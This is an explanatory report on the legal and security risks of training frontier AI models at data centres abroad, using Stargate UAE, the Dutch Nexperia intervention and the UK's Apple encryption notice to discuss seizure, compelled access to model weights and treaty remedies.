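# Seizure, espionage and theft of model weights at AI training sites abroad

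## Offshore training sites and the states with power over them

An offshore training site is a data centre in which a company trains AI models outside the country where it is headquartered. The companies at issue are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train models that are among the most capable of their time. Training these models takes so many specialised chips and so much electricity that governments now compete to host the sites.

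At least two governments have power over a training site abroad. The host state is where the site is located. The home state is where the developer has its headquarters, and its law still applies to the developer abroad. Any other state that might spy on the site, attack it or use its computing power is a third state. For Stargate UAE, a cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI's use, the United Arab Emirates is the host state, the United States is the home state, and Iran and China are third states.

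Relocation means moving a training run, or the site for future runs, to another country. The developer gains whatever benefits the host offers, but its chips, staff and models come within reach of the host's police, courts and intelligence services. This exposure may deter developers who might otherwise relocate because of regulation at home. Whether it does depends in part on what a site contains and who controls each part of it.

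### What a training run needs and what the site then holds

A training run is the computation that produces a model, using thousands of chips for weeks or months. The model consists mainly of a vast set of numbers called model weights. The chips process the training data in batches. After each batch, they measure how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the gap. The chips must combine their results at every step, so developers usually place them close together and connect them with very fast links. Chips fail often at this scale, so developers save copies of the weights during the run, called checkpoints, from which the computation can restart.

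Electricity is the hardest input to find. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) says a large AI data centre often needs a gigawatt or more, plus high-capacity grid connections, cooling systems and scarce electrical equipment. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The site also needs a network connection so the developer can send in code and data and retrieve the finished weights. Researchers can direct a training run from another continent, but technicians and guards have to be on site to replace failed parts, maintain the cooling and secure the building.

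Once a training run is under way, the site holds chips, code, training data, checkpoints and, at the end, the finished weights. A developer notices at once if its chips are stolen, but a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place. Whoever holds the copy can then run the model on other machines. Some chips are also easier to steal than others. Brookings notes that standalone processors such as Nvidia's H100 are small enough to smuggle, while the much larger Cerebras WSE-3 is far harder to carry off.

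### Why training can move and inference often cannot

Inference means running the finished model to answer users. Brookings recommends placing inference near users because they wait for each reply and network delays lengthen that wait. Some customers also want the processing to stay inside their country. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi Crown Prince meets OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026) reported that ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, signed an agreement in November 2026 to use OpenAI's models on computers within the UAE.

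Training can take place far from users because nobody is waiting for an immediate response. A developer can send the data to a site in a desert or near the Arctic Circle, train the model there, and then move the weights elsewhere to serve customers. The line between training and inference has blurred, however, since researchers also run models heavily while developing new ones. A developer that trains at home but runs inference abroad must still send its weights abroad, because any site that runs a model in the ordinary way needs a complete copy of them. Only the training code, training data and unfinished checkpoints stay at home.

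### Reasons to go abroad

Access to electricity is the reason most often given for training abroad. OpenAI's talks with Emirati officials began in 2023 with the question of whether the world would have enough chips and energy for AI, according to Rod Solaimani, the company's policy lead for the region, quoted by the Emirati state news agency in *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress* (WAM, 2026). A grid connection takes years in parts of the United States, but Brookings ranks the country among the fastest in the world at getting power to a new site, which weakens any claim that shortage alone forces developers out. Supply in the Gulf is also limited. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports an estimate that the planned Abu Dhabi campus could, at full size, draw as much power as a quarter of current demand.

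Permits can matter as much as electricity supply in deciding where to build a training site. American counties have imposed moratoriums on new data centres, and several states are considering their own, because residents object to the water use, the electricity prices and the small number of jobs. Some foreign governments offer streamlined approval and subsidies instead.

A host state that invests in the AI company it hosts gains another way to influence the company's decisions, and has something to lose if the company fails. OpenAI spent much of 2025 trying to build its own data centres and found that lenders gave much better terms when a more creditworthy company such as Oracle signed the lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*. Gulf sovereign funds have money to invest, and Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government,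 investment*, wrote that regional funds were reportedly discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

The last reason to train abroad is to escape regulation, which works only against some rules. Training elsewhere avoids site-based rules, which apply because of where the data centre stands. These include grid permits and power monitoring, in which a government uses electricity data to notice large training runs. Market-based rules still apply, because they cover any company that sells or uses the model in a territory, wherever it was trained. There is little evidence that developers go abroad to escape regulation. Brookings lists permissive siting rules among the Gulf's attractions but does not mention power monitoring. OpenAI has cited energy, chips and access for users, though a company that wanted to avoid oversight would be unlikely to say so.

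### Stargate UAE

The Emirati AI company G42, the American companies OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco, and Japan's SoftBank announced Stargate UAE on 22 May 2025. Their joint statement, SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), describes a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The cluster is part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus, and reports often confuse the two. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the campus the largest such deployment outside the United States.

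G42 pays for the buildings, IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025) reported at the launch, when the partners had settled nothing beyond the first 200 megawatts. G42's subsidiary Khazna Data Centers is developing that first block, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

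G42 probably owns the chips as well. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the directory of large data centres kept by the research group Epoch AI, lists G42 as the likely owner and OpenAI as the user. The ownership is uncertain because the launch statement names Nvidia as the supplier but does not name the buyer.

On the public record, Stargate UAE is an inference site rather than a confirmed case of relocated training. In their joint statement, the partners promise "nation-scale compute" and "low latency inferencing". OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes ChatGPT for the whole country and computing capacity for users within 2,000 miles, an area with up to half the world's population. Neither text mentions training. The Nvidia systems on order can handle both training and inference, however, so the site's purpose could change without new hardware. It is included here as an example of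 how ownership and power are divided at a large site abroad.

In late November 2026 the cluster was still under construction. Epoch AI's entry of 23 November showed no working capacity and projected 200 megawatts for the start of December and the full gigawatt for January 2028. Those dates are estimates, and the newest satellite image behind them was a year old and showed two partly complete buildings and no clear sign of others. Press accounts are more recent but less exact. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described the first 200 megawatts as almost finished. G42 told Reuters in September that work was going to plan, although Reuters' sources expected the later parts of the campus to move to several locations. OpenAI's models already run on chips in the UAE for a government pilot, but Khaleej Times does not say those chips are at Stargate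 UAE.

Epoch AI projects that the complete cluster will match the computing power of about two million H100 chips, at a capital cost of $37.9 billion. Reuters puts the cost at $30 billion. OpenAI plans a larger site in the United States. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that it will have the computing power of about 5.1 million H100s by the end of 2028.

### Five roles, several states

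Developers rarely own all the infrastructure they use. At Stargate Abilene in Texas, according to a press report quoted by the blogger M.G. Siegler, the infrastructure company Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own the site, Oracle leases it for 15 years and buys the chips, and OpenAI rents the computing power. Because the site and all four companies are American, this split determines who earns what but has little bearing on which government has power over the site. At a site abroad, the same split puts different parts of the operation under the power of different states.

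| Role | What the role controls | At Stargate UAE | State with a hold through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landowner | The ground and the right to stay on it | Not named in the launch statements | UAE |
| Builder | Plans, wiring, construction crews | G42, through Khazna | UAE |
| Operator | Daily running of the machines and access to them | OpenAI and Oracle | United States |
| Chip owner | Title to the processors | Probably G42 | UAE |
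| Tenant | Weights, checkpoints, code and data | OpenAI | United States |

The last column reflects two principles of international law, which *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) sets out. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate what happens on its soil, which gives the UAE a claim over every company in the table, including OpenAI. Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act, which lets the United States give orders to Oracle and OpenAI in Abu Dhabi. These claims overlap, and neither amounts to control, which also depends on the government's power to enforce its rules, the company's willingness to comply and agreements between the states.

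The host state has the advantage of physical presence. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, who heads cyber security for the Emirati government, said in November 2026 that data centres must be secured "as sovereign assets from the first design drawing". According to his account in Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026), protection has to extend to substations, cable routes and every vendor with remote access. A tenant may welcome such protection, but it also brings the host's security services close to the systems the tenant most wants to keep private.

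Who owns the chips affects what the developer could lose. If Oracle owned the processors in Abu Dhabi, as it does in Texas, the UAE could seize an American company's property. If G42 owns them, they already belong to an Emirati company, and OpenAI risks losing the use of them.

### Who operates data centres outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues assembled a dataset of 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. They asked an AI search tool the same question about "sovereign compute projects" for each of 193 countries, searched manually where it gave no clear result, and checked every entry by hand. By the time the search ended in the third quarter of 2024, they had found projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in total. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the facility or provided cloud services there. Because chip counts are public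 for only a few projects, they used investment value as a proxy for computing power.

American companies operated 18% of the projects and accounted for 48% of the investment value, so they run relatively few but very large sites. Among projects with a reported AI use, their share was 27% by number and 56% by value. Chinese companies accounted for 5% of the total value and companies from the host country for only 11%, which suggests that a data centre on national soil is not necessarily under national control.

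The researchers then combined their result with an outside estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% gives 76%, the share of global capacity over which the United States might claim some authority. This figure is uncertain because it counts planned investment as working capacity and because China discloses little about its own sites. The researchers also found no operator for 36% of the value, though among projects with a known operator the American share rises to about three quarters. The wording of the search may have biased the sample towards projects with state backing. The dataset also predates Stargate UAE, so it does not reflect the Gulf agreements of 2025.

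Its larger limitation for the question of relocation is that it identifies who operates the machines but not whose models run on them. The presence of an American operator therefore does not establish that anyone trains a frontier model at a site. An American operator gives the United States legal power over the site, but the host state keeps its power over the land, the grid connection and the people there.

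### Host-state acts and military attack

A host state can use its position in four ways. It can seize the chips or buildings, which means taking control of them by any act, whether or not it takes title. It can compel access through a legal order to hand over data or weights or to let officials into a system. It can place or recruit spies among the staff. And it can arrange exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of weights or secrets out of the site. A third state can also spy and copy, but without the host's courts, police and border control.

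Military attack by a third state is a separate danger. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. Such an attack destroys computing capacity but does not give the attacker the model. It harms the host as well as the developer, whereas in the four host-state acts the host stands to gain at the developer's expense. A treaty can bind the host to leave the site alone, for as long as the host keeps its word, but Brookings observes that no agreement with the host can guarantee the site's physical safety. Interceptors and blast-resistant concrete may stop a drone, but they do not limit the host's own access, and where the host's forces man the air defences, its security services come closer to the site than before.

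## Seizure of chips and buildings by the host state

Seizure can take several legal forms, which differ in what the state acquires, how long the state keeps it and what it owes afterwards.

### Forms of seizure and pressure

Expropriation is the permanent taking of property. In a direct expropriation, the state transfers title to itself or to a company of its choice. In an indirect one, the owner keeps the title but loses most of what made the property valuable. Investment tribunals ask whether the owner has suffered a "substantial deprivation". Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold?*, a legal analysis of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia's case, lists acts that tribunals have counted towards such a deprivation, such as replacing the managers or running the company day to day.

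To requisition property is to take it for use in a war or another emergency, normally paying for it and returning it afterwards. A government under missile attack might requisition a data centre's generators for a hospital, or its chips for military intelligence work.

A control order leaves the company in possession of its property but lets a minister or official veto its decisions for a limited time. The Dutch government issued such an order to Nexperia in 2025.

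A host can also put pressure on a developer without seizing anything. It can ration electricity, withhold the permit for the next building, or refuse to let chips leave the country. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* says Gulf governments might also freeze payments if they concluded that Washington had broken its side of the 2025 chip agreements. Rules with another purpose can have a similar effect. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed barring data centre operators from using components from suppliers it designates as high-risk, according to Mondaq. Operators might have to remove equipment already installed, and a breach could cost up to 7% of worldwide turnover.

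A host state has reason to try pressure such as cutting off power before it seizes a site, because such pressure is easier to deny and reverse. A week without power would also stop a training run as completely as a police cordon.

### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon described in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) how a foreign investor's bargaining position weakens after it has built in the host country. Before a mining company commits its money, it can choose among countries, and the host offers generous terms to attract it. Once the mine is open, the company cannot move it, and the host can raise taxes, demand a share of the business or nationalise it. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain, because the original terms no longer reflect the two sides' bargaining strength.

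The buildings, substations and cooling plant of a training site fit this account well, but the chips fit it less well. Copper ore is worth as much to a new owner as to the old one, but an AI chip loses much of its value within a few years as newer chips do more work for the same electricity. The new owner of a seized mine can also sell the ore to any buyer, while a seized cluster still needs its supplier's parts and software. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* likewise argues that computing power, unlike oil, has no single point of capture, because chips, software, energy and data centres are separate chokepoints. A Gulf host controls the energy and the land, while American companies control the best chips and the software that runs them.

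The delivery schedule gives the host another reason to wait. Just Security cites press reports that the United States would let the UAE buy the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, for a campus that could eventually hold 2.5 million. At that rate, filling the campus would take five years. If each gigawatt costs $30 billion, Reuters' figure for Stargate UAE, a host that seized the first 200 megawatts would gain at most $6 billion of hardware. It would risk losing the remaining 4.8 gigawatts, worth $144 billion, because Washington could withdraw the export licences.

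This restraint weakens as the campus fills, since the host has more to seize and fewer deliveries to lose. It does not disappear, because the chips need replacing every few years and the host needs new licences each time. Vernon's bargain therefore applies to a training site, but each new generation of chips restores some of the investor's leverage.

The threat of lost deliveries would deter the host much less if Washington had already cut off licences over another dispute. Just Security also raises the possibility that a Gulf government will come to see AI as too important to leave under foreign control. It could then accept losing later shipments in order to seize the existing chips.

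A second supplier would weaken the threat too. CSIS considers China a viable alternative for Saudi Arabia and the UAE, though with less advanced technology. Just Security was more doubtful in 2025, when public estimates put that year's output of Huawei's AI chips at about 400,000, probably less than China itself needed. Huawei's chips would also be little help in repairing a captured Nvidia cluster, because they run on different software.

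### What a state could do with a captured cluster

A state with its own AI engineers could use the chips to train a model or to run an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. CSIS warns that governments could use chips meant for civilian purposes to jump-start military programmes. According to Just Security, American officials may also fear that the host would pool every chip on a large campus into one national project, especially if a local company owned all the chips and the American companies only rented them. A host that did not want to run the cluster could still keep it to bargain with or let a third state use it.

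Without new parts from the supplier, the host state could not keep the cluster at full strength, and technicians would have to strip some machines to repair others. The decline might be slow. If 5% of the chips failed each year, a cluster of 100,000 would still have about 86,000 after three years. Newer chips elsewhere would probably make the cluster less valuable faster than breakdowns would. Remote disabling, if the chips supported it, could stop the cluster at once.

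The state would also need people who knew how the system worked. OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate Stargate UAE, so Emirati engineers would have to take over a network that others had configured. The hardware might not come with a usable model, since the developer might have encrypted the weights or kept them elsewhere. A seized cluster is therefore most useful to a state that wants computing power for the next year or two, and is a poor basis for a lasting AI industry.

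### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics group, has owned it since 2019. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, an emergency law from 1952 that no minister had used before.

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), Nexperia could not change its assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff for one year. The minister, Karremans, could also block or reverse company decisions that he considered harmful to Nexperia or to Europe's chip supply, while normal production continued, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). He told parliament that there were serious signs that production capacity, money and intellectual property were moving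 improperly to a Chinese company owned by Nexperia's chief executive.

The act gave him wide discretion. Taylor Wessing found no criteria in the act for using these powers. The preamble refers to war, the threat of war and related extraordinary circumstances, but Wolters Kluwer notes that the act does not define those circumstances. It also notes that the government presented the order as a precaution against an emergency that had not yet happened.

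Separately, Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, a company-law court in Amsterdam, to suspend the chief executive. In October the judges did so, gave a temporary director the deciding vote and placed all but one of the shares with a trustee. Taylor Wessing reports that the judges were concerned about very large orders from a sister company in which the chief executive had a stake. Nexperia had also failed to keep a promise to the Dutch state to change its governance before a new American rule took effect. That rule would have extended US trade restrictions to companies at least half owned by a restricted firm. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) says the government had no part in the court's decisions.

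China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which packaged about 70% of the chips the company made in Europe. Carmakers ran short of chips. After talks with Beijing and a trade deal between the United States and China, Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, 50 days after he issued it.

The court's measures stayed in force, so Wingtech did not regain control. A year later, both governments had reversed their moves but Nexperia was still split along national lines, according to The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*. Wingtech had lost access to the systems of Nexperia's subsidiaries outside China, and its auditor refused to approve the 2025 accounts, according to Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference*. Wingtech's revenue fell by 58% that year. By mid-November 2026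 its shares had lost more than 70% of their value since January, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

The dispute has since reached the courts of both countries. In May 2026 Wingtech disclosed a suit in Guangdong against three Nexperia companies and three executives under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, according to Orrick's *China’s Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026). The Next Web's *Wingtech sues Nexperia in Chinese court over Dutch government’s semiconductor seizure* points out that Chinese courts have no power over the Dutch government but can act against Nexperia's operations in China. In August a Chinese court froze assets worth about $321 million, according to Infobae's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia* (2026).

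In early November Nexperia sued Wingtech in Amsterdam, for $2 billion by Wingtech's account. The court-appointed administrators had meanwhile proposed that Wingtech keep the Chinese operations while outside investors take a majority of the rest. Wingtech called this plan an expropriation. The Enterprise Chamber then ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and maintains that the order has no effect in China, according to the Chinese state-linked Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*.

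Wingtech also announced in May that it would begin arbitration against the Dutch state under the investment treaty between China and the Netherlands and claim more than $8 billion, according to NL Times' *Chinese owner of Nexperia demands $8 billion from Netherlands over government takeover*. The arbitration was under way by 3 December 2026, with a claim of up to $8 billion, according to Turner (2026), *Navigating Cross-border Disputes In The AI Industrial Revolution*.

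The case shows that a stable democracy can take control of a foreign-owned technology company at short notice. In another example, the British government ordered Nexperia in November 2022 to sell 86% of a chip factory in Wales on national security grounds. A developer that picks a host state for its courts and elections lowers the risk of seizure but does not remove it.

The Dutch government acted against Nexperia because it believed the owner was moving valuable technology out of the country. A developer that is still bringing chips in gives its host no such reason to intervene, but one that tries to leave might. An order with the same terms as the Dutch one could stop the developer for a year from shipping its chips to another country or changing its staff, which could make leaving harder than moving in.

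Retaliation by China, the home state, got the order suspended within two months but did not get the company back. The fifty days before the suspension would also be a large part of a training run. The United States might have more leverage over a host that needed American chips, though the case also suggests that a host can act under pressure from another government. Wolters Kluwer interprets the timing of the American rule as a sign that the United States influenced the Dutch decision, but the Dutch government denies that it did.

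### Claims under investment treaties

An investment treaty between two states allows a company from one to bring a claim against the other before an international tribunal. If the company wins, it normally receives money rather than the return of its property.

An investor's claim is hard to win when the state has taken control but not title. Wolters Kluwer considered an expropriation claim by Wingtech doubtful, because the minister had not yet blocked any decision and the loss of control was hypothetical. It saw better prospects in a claim that the Dutch government had breached its duty to treat investors fairly and equitably, since the government had stretched a law meant for wartime. But tribunals have required a blatant disregard of the law or a lack of good faith for such claims. Onno Hennis, a lawyer cited by Techzine, said the Netherlands can also attribute Wingtech's losses to the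 court, because the court acted so soon after the minister. He thought Wingtech was unlikely to be awarded the full amount.

A developer might have a stronger claim if the host state blocked it from re-exporting its chips. Many treaties protect the free transfer of capital, and in *Karkey v Pakistan* (2017) the tribunal applied such a clause to ships that Pakistan had detained, because the treaty counted movable property as an investment. Chips are also movable property. The host could argue that it acted for national security. The treaty between China and the Netherlands has no national security exception, but some newer treaties do.

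The developer first needs a treaty that covers it. If a local company owns the chips, as G42 probably does at Stargate UAE, the developer would have to show that its contract for computing power counts as an investment. Claims can fail at this stage. A Singapore investor's $170 million claim over three phosphate mines in Sichuan ended in 2023 when the tribunal declined jurisdiction, according to UNCTAD, the United Nations trade body.

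Treaty claims are also slow. ExxonMobil's Belgian subsidiary filed a claim against the Netherlands over the Groningen gas field on 30 September 2024. Sixteen months later the tribunal was still settling the order of proceedings, as ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026) records. It decided to hear arguments about liability before damages, according to Mealey's *Tribunal Bifurcates Oil Investors’ Claims Over Dutch Gas Tremor Levies* (2026). An award does not guarantee prompt payment. italaw's *Enforcement Proceedings* lists filings from May 2025 in a case against Nicaragua with a 2017 case number. A cluster seized at the start of such a dispute would be obsolete before the owner was paid.

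A host cannot always avoid a claim by leaving the treaty. The Netherlands left the Energy Charter Treaty, on which ExxonMobil relies, in 2025, but the treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after withdrawal, according to IISD's *Fossil Fuel Giants Challenge the Netherlands Over Groningen Gas Field Closure*. This long protection makes a treaty more useful for deterring seizure and eventually obtaining compensation than for rescuing a training run.

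### Political-risk insurance

Political-risk insurance can compensate a company sooner than a tribunal claim can. Private insurers and public agencies, such as the World Bank's guarantee agency MIGA, charge a yearly premium for cover against expropriation, war damage and restrictions on moving money out of a country. After a seizure, the company usually has to wait for a period set in the policy, often several months, to show that the loss is lasting. The insurer then pays up to an agreed limit and takes over the company's claim against the host state.

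The insurance terms suit factories and power stations better than AI clusters. Policies often pay an asset's book value (its cost minus the write-down so far), which for a three-year-old cluster may be far below the price of replacing it with current machines. A 50-day control order might also end before the policy's waiting period does. Policies usually exclude ordinary regulation, so a host that withheld permits or rationed electricity could do serious damage without triggering a payment.

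Compensation from a tribunal or insurer cannot restore lost time or the secrecy of the weights. If a seizure interrupts a training run, the developer needs a recent checkpoint stored elsewhere and another site with enough power and thousands of free chips to resume it. Even a fully compensated developer may not find that capacity for sale, and its competitors continue training in the meantime. If officials copied the weights while they controlled the building, they could still have the copy after the developer is paid.

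### Expected loss of hardware

The expected hardware loss in any year is the chance of seizure multiplied by what the hardware is still worth. At $30 billion per gigawatt, a 200-megawatt site costs $6 billion, so a 1% chance of seizure each year means an expected loss of $60 million a year at first.

Accountants spread the cost of chips over their useful life. A five-year straight-line write-down takes one fifth of the original cost off the site's value each year, so the site is worth $3.6 billion after two years and the expected loss is $36 million a year.

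| Age of the site | Remaining value | Expected yearly loss at 1% | Expected yearly loss at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | $6.0 billion | $60 million | $300 million |
| 1 year | $4.8 billion | $48 million | $240 million |
| 2 years | $3.6 billion | $36 million | $180 million |
| 3 years | $2.4 billion | $24 million | $120 million |
| 4 years | $1.2 billion | $12 million | $60 million |

At 1%, the expected losses over five years total about $180 million, or 3% of the building cost. A site that draws 200 megawatts all year uses about 1.75 billion kilowatt-hours, so the first year's expected loss of $60 million equals 3.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. Electricity that was only two cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper than at home would not offset the added risk in that year, though by the third year it roughly would.

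All these figures depend on the assumed 1% chance of seizure. Seizures of large AI clusters are too rare to estimate a rate from, and the true chance varies with the host and its relations with the home state. The relevant number is the risk abroad minus the risk at home, where the developer's own government could also seize the cluster or coerce the developer.

The five-year write-down is too fast for the buildings and grid equipment. If they made up $2 billion of the cost and lasted 20 years, the site would be worth $4.2 billion after two years, and the expected loss would be $42 million instead of $36 million.

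The calculation also assumes that the developer owns the hardware. If it rents the chips, most of the loss in the table falls on the owner and its lenders, but the developer still loses its prepaid rent, and its training run is interrupted.

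## Legal orders to hand over data, weights or access

A host state can get a developer's model without seizing the site by ordering someone with access to hand over a copy. The developer loses the secrecy of the weights, but it keeps its buildings and chips and the training run continues, so it has little to claim for under an investment treaty.

Compelled access also differs from espionage. An official with an order acts lawfully on the host's territory and, unlike a spy, doesn't have to hide from the developer, whose own engineers may do the copying. The order can still be kept secret from the public and the home state, and even from the developer if it goes to a single contractor or employee. Brookings warns that even close allies may have such powers, and that some governments can also make a company alter its operations.

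### How an order works

A host country's security service that wants the weights of a model in training first needs a legal order. Depending on the country, a minister, a judge or the service itself may be able to issue one. The service then chooses which of the companies at the site, or which of their staff, to serve with the order. The tenant usually holds any encryption keys.

Local companies are the easiest to compel because their assets and managers are in the country. A technician who lives there is even more exposed because the state can jail him, while a chief executive in California can stay away. But an order to the tenant, the AI company using the site, may be the only useful one, because encryption can leave the site's operator with nothing readable to hand over.

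The recipient's remaining choices are to comply, contest the order or refuse. Three published laws handle these steps differently.

| Step | United Kingdom: Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | China: National Intelligence Law 2017 | France: Internal Security Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | A minister, with a judicial commissioner's approval | An intelligence agency | The prime minister, after an opinion from a supervisory commission |
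| Whom it binds | Telecommunications operators, including some abroad | All organisations and citizens | Telecommunications and encryption providers |
| Secrecy | Recipient needs the minister's permission to disclose it | Recipient must protect intelligence secrets | Disclosure by anyone who helps is a crime |
| Challenge | Review by the minister, or a complaint to a tribunal | Complaint against officials who exceed their powers | Complaint to the commission, then the Council of State |
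| Cost of refusal | Court injunction | Up to 15 days' detention for obstruction, or prosecution | Up to two years in prison for withholding the means of decryption |

### The Apple dispute

The British order in the table is a technical capability notice. It compels a company to change its services so that the government can use its surveillance powers, as the campaign group Liberty (2026) explains. The notice ensures that the company can supply data, but the order to supply it comes in a separate warrant.

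The best-known notice concerned Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps encryption keys on users' own devices, so that Apple cannot read what they store in iCloud. Apple withdrew the feature from British users in February 2025, which appears to have been enough to comply, according to Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. Apple could withdraw one feature and keep the rest of its British business, but a developer with weights at a British site would have no such feature to withdraw and would have to remove the weights before an order arrived.

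Apple could not say why it had withdrawn the feature, because the law forbids recipients from confirming a notice, The Record reported. The government would not confirm it either, and asked the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, to keep the existence of Apple's legal challenge secret. The tribunal refused in April 2025, according to 11KBW (2025), the chambers of two of Apple's barristers. In February 2026 the information regulator ruled that freedom-of-information law allowed the Home Office to neither confirm nor deny holding the notice (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

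The tribunal finally confirmed the notice on 19 November 2026. The judges said that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about it (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). American politicians, including President Trump, had discussed it in public, and British officials had briefed reporters. Some of the tribunal's decisions remain sealed, according to The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*. Secrecy might last longer at an AI training site, because millions of people could see that an iCloud feature had gone, but nobody outside the developer would notice an engineer copying weights for an official.

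Contesting the notice has been slow. Because the government would not admit that the notice existed, the tribunal planned to hear the case on "assumed facts" agreed between the parties. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that the government had withdrawn the notice and issued a second one aimed at British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's challenge soon afterwards because of a "change in circumstances", according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. Apple has since brought a second complaint. The tribunal has scheduled the hearing on whether the notice is lawful for the first half of 2027, about two years after Apple withdrew the feature, by which time a training run would be long over.

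The US government achieved more than the courts did, though it did not get the British demand fully withdrawn. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review of the demand in February 2025. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* refers to agreements between the two governments and says the tribunal would not disclose the terms of any revised notice that followed. If the press reports are right, American pressure narrowed the order to British users. A similar limit would do little to protect weights, because a single copy contains the whole model.

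The British government says it needs the powers to combat terrorists and child abusers. It told Martin that strict safeguards apply and that it never has direct access to a company's systems or data. Those limits may reassure a developer about routine policing, but they matter less if the government believes the model itself is important to national security.

### Whether the wording reaches model weights

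Legislatures wrote most access laws with messages and customer records in mind. Weights are neither, so whether an order can cover them depends on how each law defines the data it applies to.

The British act applies to telecommunications operators, defined broadly enough to include companies that store communications for others. This covers cloud providers and probably chatbot services. A site that only trains models and serves no outside users fits the definition less well. However, the act also allows equipment interference (lawful hacking) to obtain communications and "any other information" from a machine, which can include weights. A technical capability notice can require a telecommunications operator to be able to assist with such hacking.

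French law covers model weights more clearly. The Internal Security Code lets the intelligence services, once authorised, copy data stored in a computer system, whether or not the data are communications. They may do so to protect France's major economic, industrial and scientific interests, among other purposes, and a frontier model could easily fall within those interests. An encryption provider must hand over the means to decrypt within 72 hours unless it can show that it is unable to. This duty is less certain to apply to a developer than the copying power is, because a developer that alone holds the keys to its own weights may not count as a provider.

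China's National Intelligence Law has the broadest wording. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work, and Article 16 lets officers enter restricted premises and examine files. Neither article distinguishes user data from a company's own technology. Lawyers for Huawei argued in 2018 that the law did not empower the state to make companies plant backdoors in telecommunications equipment, and Article 7 limits the duty to cooperation "in accordance with law". But the law does not require a judge to approve requests, and handing over an existing file demands less of a company than building a backdoor.

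American developers are unlikely to train in China, but Chinese law can also apply to Chinese operators abroad. Richardson and colleagues say that both China and the United States can compel their companies to hand over data wherever it is stored. A developer that rented computing power from a Chinese operator in a friendly country could therefore face an order from Beijing as well as from the host government. Among the projects in their dataset with an American or Chinese operator, all the investment came from Chinese companies in eight countries and from American companies in 26.

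Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law covers information about people, so it applies to model weights at most indirectly. It lets companies disclose personal data to public bodies that need it for security purposes. National Law Review's *Saudi Arabia Proposes Significant Data Protection Changes* (2026) describes a proposal that would also make companies store personal data inside the kingdom. Fines under the law reach 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million), or double for repeat violations, which a frontier developer could easily afford. The Saudi government can still use other security powers to obtain weights, and the king can create new powers by decree.

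### When home law forbids what the host orders

If the United States required a licence to export weights, an unlicensed developer ordered to give a copy to a host-country official would have to break either American law by complying or the host country's law by refusing.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced chips and required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for some companies and allied countries. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, Computer Weekly reported. On the public record, no general US control on exporting weights is now in force. Narrower rules still restrict dealings with sanctioned organisations and support for the military intelligence services of China and some other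 countries, but they would not normally apply to complying with an order from the British or Emirati authorities.

Without a licensing rule, the developer faces fewer legal risks at home but has a weaker excuse for refusing the host government. It cannot say that handing over the weights would be a crime in the United States, or that the host must first ask Washington for a licence.

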